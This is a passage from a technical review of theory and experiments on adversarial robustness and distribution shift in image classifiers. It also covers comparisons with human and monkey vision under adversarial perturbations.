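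Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning algorithm can do much better. With fewer than about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}/\log d$ examples, any classifier learned from them has an average robust accuracy at most slightly above 50%, which is the accuracy of always giving the same answer. With so few examples, the estimate of $\theta$ is weak, smaller than $\varepsilon$ in every coordinate. The attacker can cancel that estimate with one fixed shift for each class, which leaves the learner no information about the label.

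For a fixed $\varepsilon$, robust learning therefore needs on the order of $\sqrt{d}$ times as many examples, where $\sqrt{d}$ is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 picture and 388 for a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels. These figures aren't predictions for photographs, because the theorem doesn't specify the constants and the clouds don't resemble photographs. But an adversarially trained network did overfit as expected, fitting CIFAR-10's attacked training images almost perfectly while reaching only 47% robust accuracy on new images.

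The lower bound also assumes that the learner has no prior information about where the classes lie. A person, or a network with a suitable inductive bias, may need far fewer examples. Schmidt and colleagues' second problem illustrates this with inputs whose values are all 1 or −1, each matching the pattern for its class slightly more than half the time. One example is again enough for ordinary accuracy, and linear classifiers again need many more to resist attacks. But a classifier that first rounds every value to 1 or −1 erases small perturbations, so it needs only one example to resist them.

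Rounding also works on handwritten digits, because their pixels are mostly pure black or white. Adding a rounding step to a network made it nearly as robust as the best networks of the time against changes of a tenth of the pixel range. A simple built-in operation can therefore replace a lot of training data when it suits the inputs, but no such operation exists for the two clouds.

### Smooth fitting can take more parameters

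Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, link robustness to size. They measure fragility by the Lipschitz constant $L$, the largest ratio of a change in a model's output to the change in its input. Suppose that a model with $p$ parameters fits $n$ examples in $d$ dimensions so closely that it reproduces some of the random noise in their labels. Then, up to constants and logarithms,

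$$L \ge \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}} .$$

A network needs only about $n$ parameters to fit $n$ examples, but with so few, $L$ is at least about $\sqrt{d}$. Keeping $L$ near 1 takes about $nd$ parameters. MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each, so $nd$ is $60{,}000 \times 784 = 47{,}040{,}000$.

| Parameters | Smallest possible $L$, up to constants |
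|---|---|
| 60,000 | 28 |
| 600,000 | 8.9 |
| 3,000,000 | 4.0 |
| 47,040,000 | 1 |

The proof relies on isoperimetry, a property of high-dimensional spheres and many other shapes that makes a smooth function take nearly the same value almost everywhere. If the labels are random, half 1 and half −1, the probability that a given smooth function matches them all is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A model with $p$ adjustable parameters amounts to roughly $e^p$ distinct functions, so at least one is likely to fit only if $p$ is about $nd/L^2$ or more, which rearranges to the law.

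About $nd$ parameters are also enough, because a model can store every training example with its label and put a smooth bump around each one. Such a model only memorises its data, so meeting the law is not evidence of understanding.

In practice, networks need fewer parameters than the raw count of 47 million. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments on the digits, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million, a sixteenth of the raw count. Bubeck and Sellke reply that digits vary in far fewer than 784 independent ways. An effective dimension of 15 to 150 would lower the requirement to between 1 and 9 million parameters.

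They call this comparison highly speculative, and its result depends heavily on the effective dimension they assume. For the full ImageNet collection of 14 million images, they assume a few thousand and arrive at 10 to 100 billion parameters, far more than any robustly trained network had. They also cite an estimate of about 40, which would give 560 million parameters, within the range of the networks that researchers had already trained. But they warn that such estimates of the dimension may be too low for this purpose.

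Later work shows that the number of parameters needed depends on the assumptions. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) extends the requirement of about $nd$ parameters from predicting numbers to classification, but *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) finds that about $n$ may be enough for data without the isoperimetric property. According to *Does Order Matter* (2026), one bound for general data grows only as $n^{1/d}$. For the digits, this is about 1.01, so the bound rules out almost nothing.

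Bubeck and Sellke's law of robustness also assumes a limit on the size of the weights, and they prove that three-layer networks can violate the law without that limit. An earlier conjecture about two-layer networks assumes no such limit, and *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) addresses that case.

The law supports the view that fragile networks are too small, but only for networks that memorise noise, and training can stop before they do. If the labels follow a simple rule, a small model that contains the rule can be both accurate and smooth. The law is therefore compatible with the claim that fragile networks are missing structure.

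### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) attribute adversarial examples to the geometry of high-dimensional space. They trained networks to classify points in 500 dimensions as lying on a sphere of radius 1 or a concentric sphere of radius 1.3. The classes don't overlap, and a point's distance from the centre is enough to tell them apart.

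A ReLU network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million new ones. But a gradient search still found errors on the spheres, at an average distance of 0.18 from a random point on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest pair among 10,000 random points was 1.25 apart.

Suppose that a model correctly classifies a share $p$ of the inner sphere. Gilmer and colleagues proved that the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

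$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{d}} ,$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the number of standard deviations below which a share $p$ of a normal distribution lies. With 500 dimensions and an error rate of 1%, the limit is $2.33/22.4$, or 0.10. With one error in a million it is 0.21, so making errors ten thousand times rarer only doubles the distance.

Errors on a sphere are farthest from the other points when they form a single cap around a pole. In high dimensions, though, nearly all of the sphere's area lies close to its equator. Even a cap with 1% of the area therefore reaches almost to the equator, and most points on the sphere are near the cap's edge.

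This argument applies to any model that makes some errors, but a model that makes none has no adversarial examples. Gilmer and colleagues tried a network that squares its inputs. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid, $\sum_i \alpha_i z_i^2 = 1$, where $z$ is a rotated copy of the input, and it makes no errors if every $\alpha_i$ lies between $1/1.3^2 \approx 0.59$ and 1. Trained the same way as the ReLU network, it ended up with all 500 coefficients in this range and so had no adversarial examples.

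When trained on only 1 million points, the squaring network also made no errors in 20 million tests, but most of its coefficients were wrong. On a typical point, the coefficients that are too large offset those that are too small, but an attacker can upset this balance by moving the point along the worst directions. The training objective also contributes to this vulnerability, since further training from a perfect solution lowered the average loss but brought adversarial examples back within 1,000 steps.

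These experiments support the missing-structure claim more strongly than the theorem does, because a design that suited the rule removed every error. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) also obtained a robust classifier for the two spheres, using features built from the distances between points.

Geometry explains much less of the brittleness on real images. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of the digits and lies at an average distance of 6.59 from them. An ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of only 1.3, so the geometry would allow a far more robust classifier with a similar error rate. Adversarial training also suggests that ordinary image classifiers are less robust than geometry allows, because it makes them more robust even though they make more errors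 on clean images.

### Networks with random weights

A network can have adversarial examples before it is trained. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) proves this for networks with independent random weights and a single output, whose sign is the predicted class. For any given input with $d$ values, there is very probably a change of about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of the input's length that flips the sign. For a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, that is 0.26% times a constant that grows with the number of layers.

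The reason is easiest to see in a linear function, $f(x) = w \cdot x$. In high dimensions a random $w$ is almost perpendicular to $x$, so the output is only about $\|w\|\,\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$. Moving $x$ along $w$ changes the output by $\|w\|$ per unit of distance, so a step of length about $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$ is enough to cancel the output. Bartlett and colleagues show that the gradient of a random ReLU network hardly changes over much larger distances than this, so the network behaves like a linear function there.

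As written, their proof requires layers far wider than any real network's, with a minimum width that involves a logarithm raised to a power of at least 240. Earlier experiments did find the effect in random networks with several layers, and *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) covers convolutional ones. Depth can also remove the effect, because a sufficiently deep random network computes an almost constant function, so an attacker cannot flip its output.

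A random network's outputs are arbitrary, so flipping one is not really an error. The result for random networks matters only if training preserves their near-linear behaviour. *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (2022) proves that networks stay vulnerable under any training algorithm if their weights barely move from their random starting values. In practice, weights can move much further, and adversarial training makes networks considerably more robust.

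### When training passes over a robust solution

Sometimes a network could represent a robust solution, but training leads it to a fragile one. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, illustrate this with $d$ training examples. Example $x_j$ has the value $\sqrt{d}$ in position $j$ and zeros elsewhere. Half the examples have the label $y_j = 1$ and half have −1. Two networks with one ReLU unit per example both classify them all correctly:

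$$N(x) = \sum_j y_j \max\Big(0,\ \tfrac{2}{d}\,x_j \cdot x - 1\Big), \qquad N'(x) = \sum_j y_j \max\Big(0,\ \tfrac{1}{d}\,x_j \cdot x\Big)$$

In the first network, each example activates its own unit and leaves the others well below their thresholds. Flipping an answer takes a change of length at least $\sqrt{d}/2$, which is 50 in 10,000 dimensions. In the second network, the other units are exactly at their thresholds, so any increase in their input activates them. Adding $4/\sqrt{d}$ at every position that belongs to a negative example activates $d/2$ units by $4/d$ each, which lowers a positive example's output from 1 to −1. This change has length 2.8 for any $d$.

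Training tends towards solutions like the second because its weights are smaller. Earlier theorists had proved that gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, drives such networks towards a stationary point of the problem

$$\min_\theta \tfrac{1}{2}\|\theta\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i N_\theta(x_i) \ge 1 \ \text{ for every } i .$$

This favors small weights as long as every training example has an output of at least 1 on the correct side. The thresholds that protect the first network add to its weights without improving the fit. Vardi and colleagues proved that when the training examples are nearly perpendicular and there aren't too many of them, every such stationary point is fragile, however wide the network. A single perturbation, with its sign reversed for the other class, flips the classification of every training example. This perturbation depends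 only on the data, so it also works on other networks trained on the same data.

The theorem covers only about $\sqrt{d}$ examples if their directions are random. In experiments with up to $d^{1.5}$ examples, a single short perturbation still flipped the classification of at least 92% of the training set. Networks with 100 and 8,000 units were about equally fragile.

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, removed two limitations by allowing any number of examples and studying robustness on new ones. Their data form clusters whose centres are nearly perpendicular. With only slightly more examples than clusters, gradient flow finds a network that classifies new examples well. But a small perturbation flips its answers, even though a robust network exists. This holds at any width, so training may not produce a robust network even when the network has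 as many parameters as Bubeck and Sellke's law requires for robustness.

These proofs cover two-layer networks with ordinary training, and the outcome can differ under other conditions. For example, *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (2026) cites a proof that gradient flow learns robust classifiers for one family of perpendicular clusters. The results agree with those of adversarial training, which made the same architecture much more robust by changing only the objective.

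### Why ReLU networks continue in straight lines

Distribution shift has a separate theory. A ReLU unit outputs zero up to a threshold and then rises in a straight line. As an input moves away from the origin in a fixed direction, it crosses each unit's threshold at most once. After the last crossing, each unit's output is either zero or changing at a constant rate, so their sum also changes at a constant rate.

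This argument does not establish how far away the straight part begins. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, found that it begins almost immediately outside the training range. They proved that for very wide two-layer networks the slope approaches a constant at a rate of $1/t$, where $t$ is the distance travelled. Their experiments gave the same result for networks of various depths and widths.

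For example, a network that learns $x^2$ from values between −3 and 3 has a slope of about 6 at $x = 3$, so beyond that point it continues roughly along the line $6x - 9$. At $x = 6$ it gives about 27 instead of 36, and at $x = 100$ it gives about 591 instead of 10,000.

Xu and colleagues also proved that these networks extrapolate linear rules correctly if the training data cover every direction from the origin. In their experiments, the networks failed when one input had the same value throughout training, as Marcus's copying network had under the same condition.

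The remedy for other rules is to build in the right curve or operation. Suppose that a network has to find the shortest route to each point $u$ on a map. A standard method repeats the step

$$\text{dist}(u) = \min_v \big[\text{dist}(v) + \text{length}(v, u)\big],$$

where $v$ runs over the neighbours of $u$. A network that adds up information from the neighbours has to learn the minimum from data, and what it learns holds only near the training examples. If the architecture takes the minimum itself, only addition remains to be learned, and addition is linear. Xu and colleagues found that networks designed like this coped with larger maps and unfamiliar lengths, and proved a simplified case.

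This clearly supports the missing-structure claim, because the built-in minimum operation is unnecessary on familiar inputs but crucial outside them. But the designer has to know which operation to build in. The theory also barely applies to AlexNet's errors on sketches, because pixel values have a fixed range and moving a photograph's pixel values further in the same direction does not produce a sketch.

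### Does generalization require an exact match?

Results like these underlie Rocha and colleagues' criterion that a model generalizes outside its training data only if it has the same structure as the process that generated the data. The structures are the same when the parts and operations of the model correspond to those of the process for every permitted input. A model that multiplies $x$ by itself meets the criterion for $x^2$, but a chain of straight segments does not, however closely it follows the curve. They state that the criterion is not a theorem and defend it by how well it predicts known successes and failures.

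One of several apparent counterexamples is a ReLU network trained on both sides of zero, which learns $|x|$ and extrapolates it almost perfectly. This fits the criterion because $|x|$ consists of two straight pieces, which ReLU units can represent exactly. The training data must still include every corner, so a network trained on three teeth of a fifty-tooth sawtooth curve will not reproduce the other forty-seven.

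Other researchers have found that networks with high-dimensional inputs often output a constant far from their training data, instead of extrapolating in a straight line. Rocha and colleagues therefore limit their account of runaway errors to networks with unbounded outputs. The criterion still applies, since a constant output isn't the right rule either.

Two systems apply learned relations to items that were not in their training data. ESBN stores abstract keys separately from the images they stand for, so the component that learns rules never processes the images. Rocha and colleagues count ESBN as support for their argument because a designer built in this separation. GraIL predicts missing links in networks of facts and works on entirely new entities, but it scores each candidate link with an ordinary learned approximation. Rocha and colleagues concede that GraIL generalizes without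 being exact.

The word "generalizes" in the criterion is ambiguous. If it means being exactly right on every possible input, the criterion is close to true by definition. If it means doing well on unfamiliar inputs, GraIL is a counterexample, and so are the image models that matched people on LAION-C's distortions. It is also unclear what an exact match would be for recognising a dog in a sketch, which people do without any known formula.

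In their own experiment, the researchers trained models to predict $\sin(x^2 + y^2)$ from points between 1 and 2.2 from the origin. Because the function repeats, anyone who knows the formula can use those points to work out the answers to 56.3% of the test queries further out. A search through possible formulas found the right one, which gave these answers to within rounding error. A group of neural networks had an average error of 4.43, although the function's values stay between −1 and 1. But the search failed when the researchers removed sine from its list of allowed operations.

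Rocha and colleagues describe results that would change their minds, including accuracy that keeps improving with more data or larger networks on a rule the architecture can't represent exactly. The scaling experiments of Redhardt and colleagues come fairly close to this. Their tasks multiply one input by another, which ReLU units can only approximate, yet larger networks trained on more tasks became almost perfect on new ones. But the new tasks recombined familiar values without going beyond their range.

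### What an adaptable agent must have learned

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent with low regret under a large enough set of distribution shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of the process that generates its data. Regret is how far the agent's results fall short of the best possible. The model becomes exact as the agent's decisions become optimal.

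The proof works by reconstructing the causal model from the agent's decisions. For example, suppose that a doctor should treat a patient only when the chance of illness exceeds 20%. An observer who varies the conditions step by step can tell when that chance passes 20%, because a good doctor's decision changes there. With enough such observations, the observer can work out how the causes combine. Richens and Everitt used this method to recover causal relations from an agent's behaviour on synthetic data.

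The result supports Marcus and Bengio's view that broad adaptation depends on causal knowledge. It does not apply to a classifier that only has to handle blur and sketches, because those are far too few shifts. Although the agent must learn a causal model, the result does not show that designers must build one in. A standard network could meet the condition if it learned the model by training in many environments, and Richens and Everitt argue that such training gives agents an incentive to learn one.

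## Comparisons with human and animal vision

The missing-structure claim relies on human vision as proof that robust vision is possible. Researchers have tested this premise by computing perturbations on a network, since they can't follow gradients through a brain, and checking whether the perturbed images also affect people or monkeys. Attacks computed on one system and transferred to another are usually weaker than direct attacks, so these experiments can show that human or monkey vision is vulnerable but can't show that it is robust.

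### Subtle changes that sway people

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, attacked ten convolutional networks at once, because a picture that fools many networks is more likely to fool another observer. They also blurred the networks' input away from the centre, as the eye does. Thirty-eight people then saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a burst of high-contrast patterns, and chose between two answers such as "cat" and "dog". Each pixel value could change by up to 32/255, eight times the usual limit for ImageNet on RobustBench. People could see a change of this size, but given enough time would usually still name the original animal.

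To check whether the perturbations caused mistakes just by spoiling the picture, the researchers also tried each one upside down, which keeps its strength but breaks its match with the picture. The upside-down version hardly affected two networks not used in the attack, while the intended version fooled them 57% to 89% of the time. Most people also made more mistakes with the intended version (22 of 35 for cats and dogs), but the effect was modest. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with the same design and the same numbers of participants, and reports an average increase in errors of 4 to 9 percentage points.

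In another condition neither answer was right, so someone sorting cats from dogs might see an aeroplane altered towards "dog". People chose the targeted answer more often than chance in all three groups of pictures, which shows that the perturbations biased them towards that answer and didn't merely confuse them.

Elsayed and colleagues suggest that feedback in the brain may protect people from adversarial perturbations when they have longer to look, but the evidence is thin. When Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit, 50 people still got 13.5% of the altered cat and dog images wrong, compared with 8.9% of the control images. The researchers suspect that perturbations this large sometimes cover the parts of an animal that people need to see.

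Their main experiments avoided this problem by using smaller changes, from 2/255 to 16/255, and letting people look for as long as they liked. In one, people saw two versions of the same photograph, one altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and had to say which looked more like a cat. The photograph itself showed something unrelated, such as an omelette, so its obvious content couldn't guide the choice. About 390 people took part. With changes of only 2/255, 52% of their choices matched the networks' prediction, compared with 85.3% for a network that was not used to make the pictures.

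These percentages understate the difference, because guessing gives 50%. If the perturbation decides a share $p$ of the choices and the rest are coin tosses, the predicted answer comes up with frequency

$$a = p + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-p), \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = 2a - 1 .$$

This gives 4% for people and about 71% for the network. People share only a small part of the networks' sensitivity. They also seldom misname a single altered picture, even at 16/255.

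People found perturbations made with a transformer more convincing than those made with a convolutional network, even though convolution was inspired by the visual cortex. The transformer's perturbations followed the edges in the pictures more closely. Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks respond to some of the same statistical patterns in photographs, regardless of how similar their architectures are.

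### From monkey neurons to human reports

Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological* *neural representations*, attacked the brain more directly. They recorded from 21 sites in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of its main pathway for recognising objects. They fitted an adversarially trained network to the sites' responses, used it to compute pictures that should change each response as much as possible, and showed these to the monkey. The new recordings improved the model for the next day's attack, over six days. To compare the sites with units in a network, they measured

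$$\tilde s_i(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{\sigma_i}\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon} \big|r_i(x) - r_i(x+\delta)\big|\Big],$$

where $r_i$ is the response of site $i$ and $\sigma_i$ is its standard deviation over unaltered pictures.

The sites were about ten times less sensitive than units in an ordinary ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than units in adversarially trained networks. The attack relied on an imperfect model, so the sites' true sensitivity must be at least as high as measured. On average, a perturbation of length 4 raised a site's response to its least preferred kind of picture to the level of its most preferred kind. For comparison, turning a single black pixel white is a perturbation of length 1.73. At length 10, responses reached 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for the preferred pictures.

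Guo and colleagues saw a paradox in this, because perception seems robust while the neurons behind it are not. Perhaps perception is less robust than it seems, or perhaps later processing corrects the errors. Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022) replied in *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)* that there is no paradox, because a system with fragile neurons can still be robust if recognition depends on many of them together. If a decision averages 100 neurons, doubling the response of one changes the average by only about 1%. The objection seems right, since the experiment attacked each site separately and didn't test whether the monkey misidentified anything. An attack on many neurons at once could be more damaging.

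Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), two of whom had worked with Guo, tested human perception in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*. They showed 119 people altered pictures for 200 milliseconds each and asked them to choose among nine kinds of animal. The perturbations had lengths of up to 30, compared with a typical distance of about 130 between two ImageNet pictures. Perturbations from an ordinary ResNet-50 had almost no effect on people, but with those from an adversarially trained ResNet-50, about 90% of reports at length 30 no longer named the original animal. When the researchers targeted a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% expected from guessing. Blending in a picture from the target category did not have this effect at the same length.

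The results were much the same for viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds, which is further evidence against the idea that extra time for feedback protects people. People needed about twice as large a perturbation as a second robust network for the same disruption. But that network had the same architecture and training as the one that made the pictures, so attacks would transfer to it more easily than to a brain, and even a factor of two may overstate the human advantage over robust networks.

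It is less clear that these people were wrong. Guo and colleagues had warned that once a perturbation's length exceeds about 20, anyone can fool people by pasting a new object into the picture. If an altered photograph of a dog now shows a recognisable crab, "crab" is a reasonable answer. The same problem explains why people would score only about 90% on attacked CIFAR-10 images. Gaziv and colleagues establish more firmly that robust networks can find changes that matter to people, and that some of these changes are smaller than researchers had expected.

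The table puts the four experiments on one scale by dividing each perturbation evenly over the values in a picture.

| Observer | Viewing time | Typical change to each pixel value, out of 255 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 people | 63–71 ms | Up to 32 | Errors 4 to 9 points above the control |
| About 390 people | No limit | Up to 2 | 52% of choices in the predicted direction, against 50% by chance |
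| Monkey, 17 sites | 100 ms | 2.6 | Least preferred pictures excite a site as much as preferred ones |
| 119 people | 200 ms | 20 | About 90% of reports no longer name the original animal |

None of these experiments made people reliably misname pictures with changes as small as those that reduce ordinary networks to 0% accuracy. The premise that people are more robust is therefore well supported for comparisons with ordinary networks, but much weaker for comparisons with adversarially trained networks, which have the same architecture.

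### Images on which robust networks disagree

An adversarially trained network that can find changes affecting human perception might also be expected to draw the lines between categories where people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested this in November 2026 with four of the most robust ImageNet classifiers, two convolutional and two based on transformers. They made pictures on which two of the classifiers confidently disagreed. An image generator turned 130 numbers into a picture $x$, and a search program adjusted the numbers to minimise

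$$-\log f_1(A \mid x) - \log f_2(B \mid x) .$$

This is small only when the first classifier gives a high probability to class $A$ and the second to class $B$. For example, one might classify the image as a lion and the other as a race car. The search used no gradients, so gradient masking couldn't interfere with it.

The researchers kept 1,008 pictures, covering all six pairs of classifiers and eight categories. Sixty people then chose between the same two answers, with no time limit. Ten people judged each picture.

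| Prediction of a person's choice | Pictures | Correct, % |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the four classifiers | Made to set it against another | 48.6–51.3 |
| Majority of the other nine people | The same | 85.0–86.8 |
| Each of the four classifiers | Made to set two others against each other | 64.6–72.0 |
| 17 further robust classifiers, average | All | 67.3 |
| One other person, average | All | 81.3 |

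The low scores in the first row result largely from how the researchers chose the pictures. The two classifiers always gave opposite answers, so exactly one of them matched each person's answer. The four scores therefore had to average 50%, however closely the classifiers resembled people in general. The researchers also searched for each classifier's peculiar mistakes and passed over the many pictures on which classifiers and people all agree. A score near 50% on such pictures is weak evidence of how often a robust classifier would disagree with people on ordinary photographs.

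The experiment could have detected a classifier that stood out. When Reznik and colleagues simulated people who shared one classifier's preferences but varied as much as real people do, that classifier scored 85.5% to 87.9%. The other three would have to average about 38% for all four to average 50%. In the real experiment, none of the four stood out, even on pictures where all ten people agreed. So a search can find flaws in each classifier, and none comes close to matching an average person.

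The 17 further classifiers give a fairer estimate, because the pictures weren't designed to expose their mistakes. Their agreement with people was 17 points above chance, compared with 31 points for agreement between people. Some of this gap may also come from the choice of pictures. Every picture came from a disagreement between robust classifiers, and several of the 17 have designs similar to the original four, so they probably make some of the same mistakes.

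Among the 17 networks, the more robust ones did not agree more closely with people. But all 17 were fairly robust, with no ordinary networks for comparison, so the study can't show whether adversarial training brings a network closer to people. In earlier work on small pictures, when a robust network and an ordinary one disagreed, people tended to agree with the robust one. The generated pictures also lie outside the small regions that adversarial training protects. Reznik and colleagues suggest trying generative classifiers, which would change the objective but not necessarily the architecture.

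The comparison is also unequal because nobody can search for images that fool a particular person, as researchers can for a particular network. Individual people may therefore have weaknesses of their own that no experiment has found.

### Ranking distortions by human difficulty

For blur, noise and other ordinary distortions, the difficulty is finding a common scale. A blur setting can't be compared directly with a noise setting, and an average over all strengths mixes easy pictures with ones that nobody can recognise. In March 2026, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, proposed ranking distortions by how much they lower human accuracy. They convert each accuracy $a$ to $\ell = \ln\frac{a}{1-a}$, which spreads out values close to 100%, and compute

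$$\Delta = \frac{\bar \ell_{\text{distorted}} - \bar \ell_{\text{undistorted}}}{s_{\text{undistorted}}},$$

where the bars are averages over people and $s$ is the standard deviation on undistorted pictures. In their data, the undistorted average was 2.14, or about 89% accuracy, and $s$ was 0.28. A distortion that lowered people's accuracy to 70% would have $\ell = 0.85$ and so a score of about −4.6.

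Xu and colleagues applied this to an existing set of human responses covering 16 object categories and 14 kinds of test picture. They used a statistical fit to sort the conditions into four groups, from barely harder than normal to so hard that people were guessing. They left the hardest group out of the comparison with networks because guessing gives no human pattern to match. People's mistakes depended more on how hard the pictures were than on the kind of distortion, which supports the choice of scale.

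They then measured whether 31 models fail on the same pictures as people (error consistency), and how often a model and a person give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They divided each model's score by the score for pairs of people, because people also agree less as pictures get harder.

| Difficulty for people | Closest to people | Furthest from people |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Vision-language models and convolutional networks | Vision transformers |
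| Severe | Vision-language models and vision transformers | Convolutional networks |

Averaging over both levels would have hidden this reversal. On badly blurred or noisy pictures, the convolutional networks' error consistency with people fell almost to zero. The convolutional networks and most of the transformers were trained on the same ImageNet photographs, so architecture may explain part of the reversal, although their training methods also differed. The vision-language models, such as CLIP, were trained on far more data and also learned from captions.

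No model agreed with people nearly as closely as people agreed with each other. LAION-C lacked this human baseline. The baseline here is still rough because each condition had only four people.

### What a difference can show

The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that comparisons like these often confuse performance, which is what a system does in a particular test, with competence, which is what it knows. A tired speaker may stumble over a sentence without having forgotten the grammar. Similarly, a network and a person may give different answers because the test treats them differently. A network receives every pixel at full sharpness, while the eye sees fine detail only near the centre of its gaze, so some perturbations may never reach the brain. A classifier also has to choose a label from a fixed list, even for a meaningless pattern, whereas a person can say that a cloud looks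 like a dog without believing that it is one.

Firestone proposes putting people and networks under similar limits before comparing them. He and Zhenglong Zhou had done this in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019), where they showed people pictures that fool networks and asked which label a machine would choose. People scored well above chance. One test used attacks that could make a network call a daisy a jaguar by altering only 2% of the pixels, near the picture's border. Marin Dujmović, Gaurav Malhotra and Jeffrey Bowers replied in 2020 that the agreement between people and networks was weak and depended on which pictures were chosen and how the test was designed.

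Firestone's argument weakens any inference from the panda example alone that networks are missing an ingredient. In the experiments with pairs of photographs, people and networks faced the same forced choice and showed some shared sensitivity, but the perturbation still swayed the network far more. The conditions were still not fully equal, because the researchers had computed the perturbation on networks.

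In 2020 the philosopher Cameron Buckner questioned a different step, the inference that a network's answer is ignorant if it relies on a pattern people can't see. Buckner argues that such a pattern may be noise, a real regularity that people can't perceive, or an artefact, meaning a systematic effect of the way a system processes its input. The change in pitch of a passing train's horn, known as the Doppler effect, is an artefact. A naive listener might think that the horn itself had changed, but a forecaster who understands the effect can use it to measure how fast a storm is approaching.

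An example from mathematics is closer to networks. If someone approximates a sudden jump in a signal by adding up smooth waves, the result overshoots beside the jump. Adding more waves moves the overshoot closer to the jump but never removes it. The overshoot reliably marks where the jump is, even though it misrepresents the signal's height. Similarly, Ilyas and colleagues showed that fragile patterns help to classify real photographs, but this doesn't settle whether the patterns belong to the photographs or arise partly from how networks process them. Buckner proposes training networks of different designs on the same data, because a pattern that all of them find is less likely to be an artefact of any one design.

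The distinction matters most where nobody knows the right answer in advance, as in predicting how a protein folds, because there a pattern that people can't grasp may be a discovery. Such a pattern is less useful to an image classifier, whose task is to name what people see in the picture. A network that calls a panda a gibbon has made a mistake even if it relied on a real pattern. In that case, the mistake would come from using different patterns than people do, not from failing to learn any.

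Bowers and colleagues made the opposing case in 2022. They argued that most evidence for a resemblance between networks and human vision comes from scores for predicting people's answers or brain recordings, and that a good score doesn't require a similar mechanism. In ordinary photographs, shape and texture go together, so a network that uses only texture can predict the answers of a person who uses shape. To tell which one a network uses, an experiment has to change one and keep the other, as the picture of a cat with elephant skin does. Bowers and colleagues argued that networks fail to reproduce most of what psychologists have found in controlled experiments of this kind. Differences found in such experiments are harder to blame on the test conditions.

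Their criticism applies only partly to the work on monkeys and robust networks. Guo, Gaziv and their colleagues altered pictures and predicted the effects, rather than only correlating responses. But each perturbation changed many features at once, so a successful prediction doesn't show which features the brain and the network share.

Bowers and colleagues give good reason to think that standard networks recognise objects differently from people. But Geirhos and colleagues made a ResNet-50 prefer shape to texture by changing only its training images, so the architecture may not be responsible for the difference.
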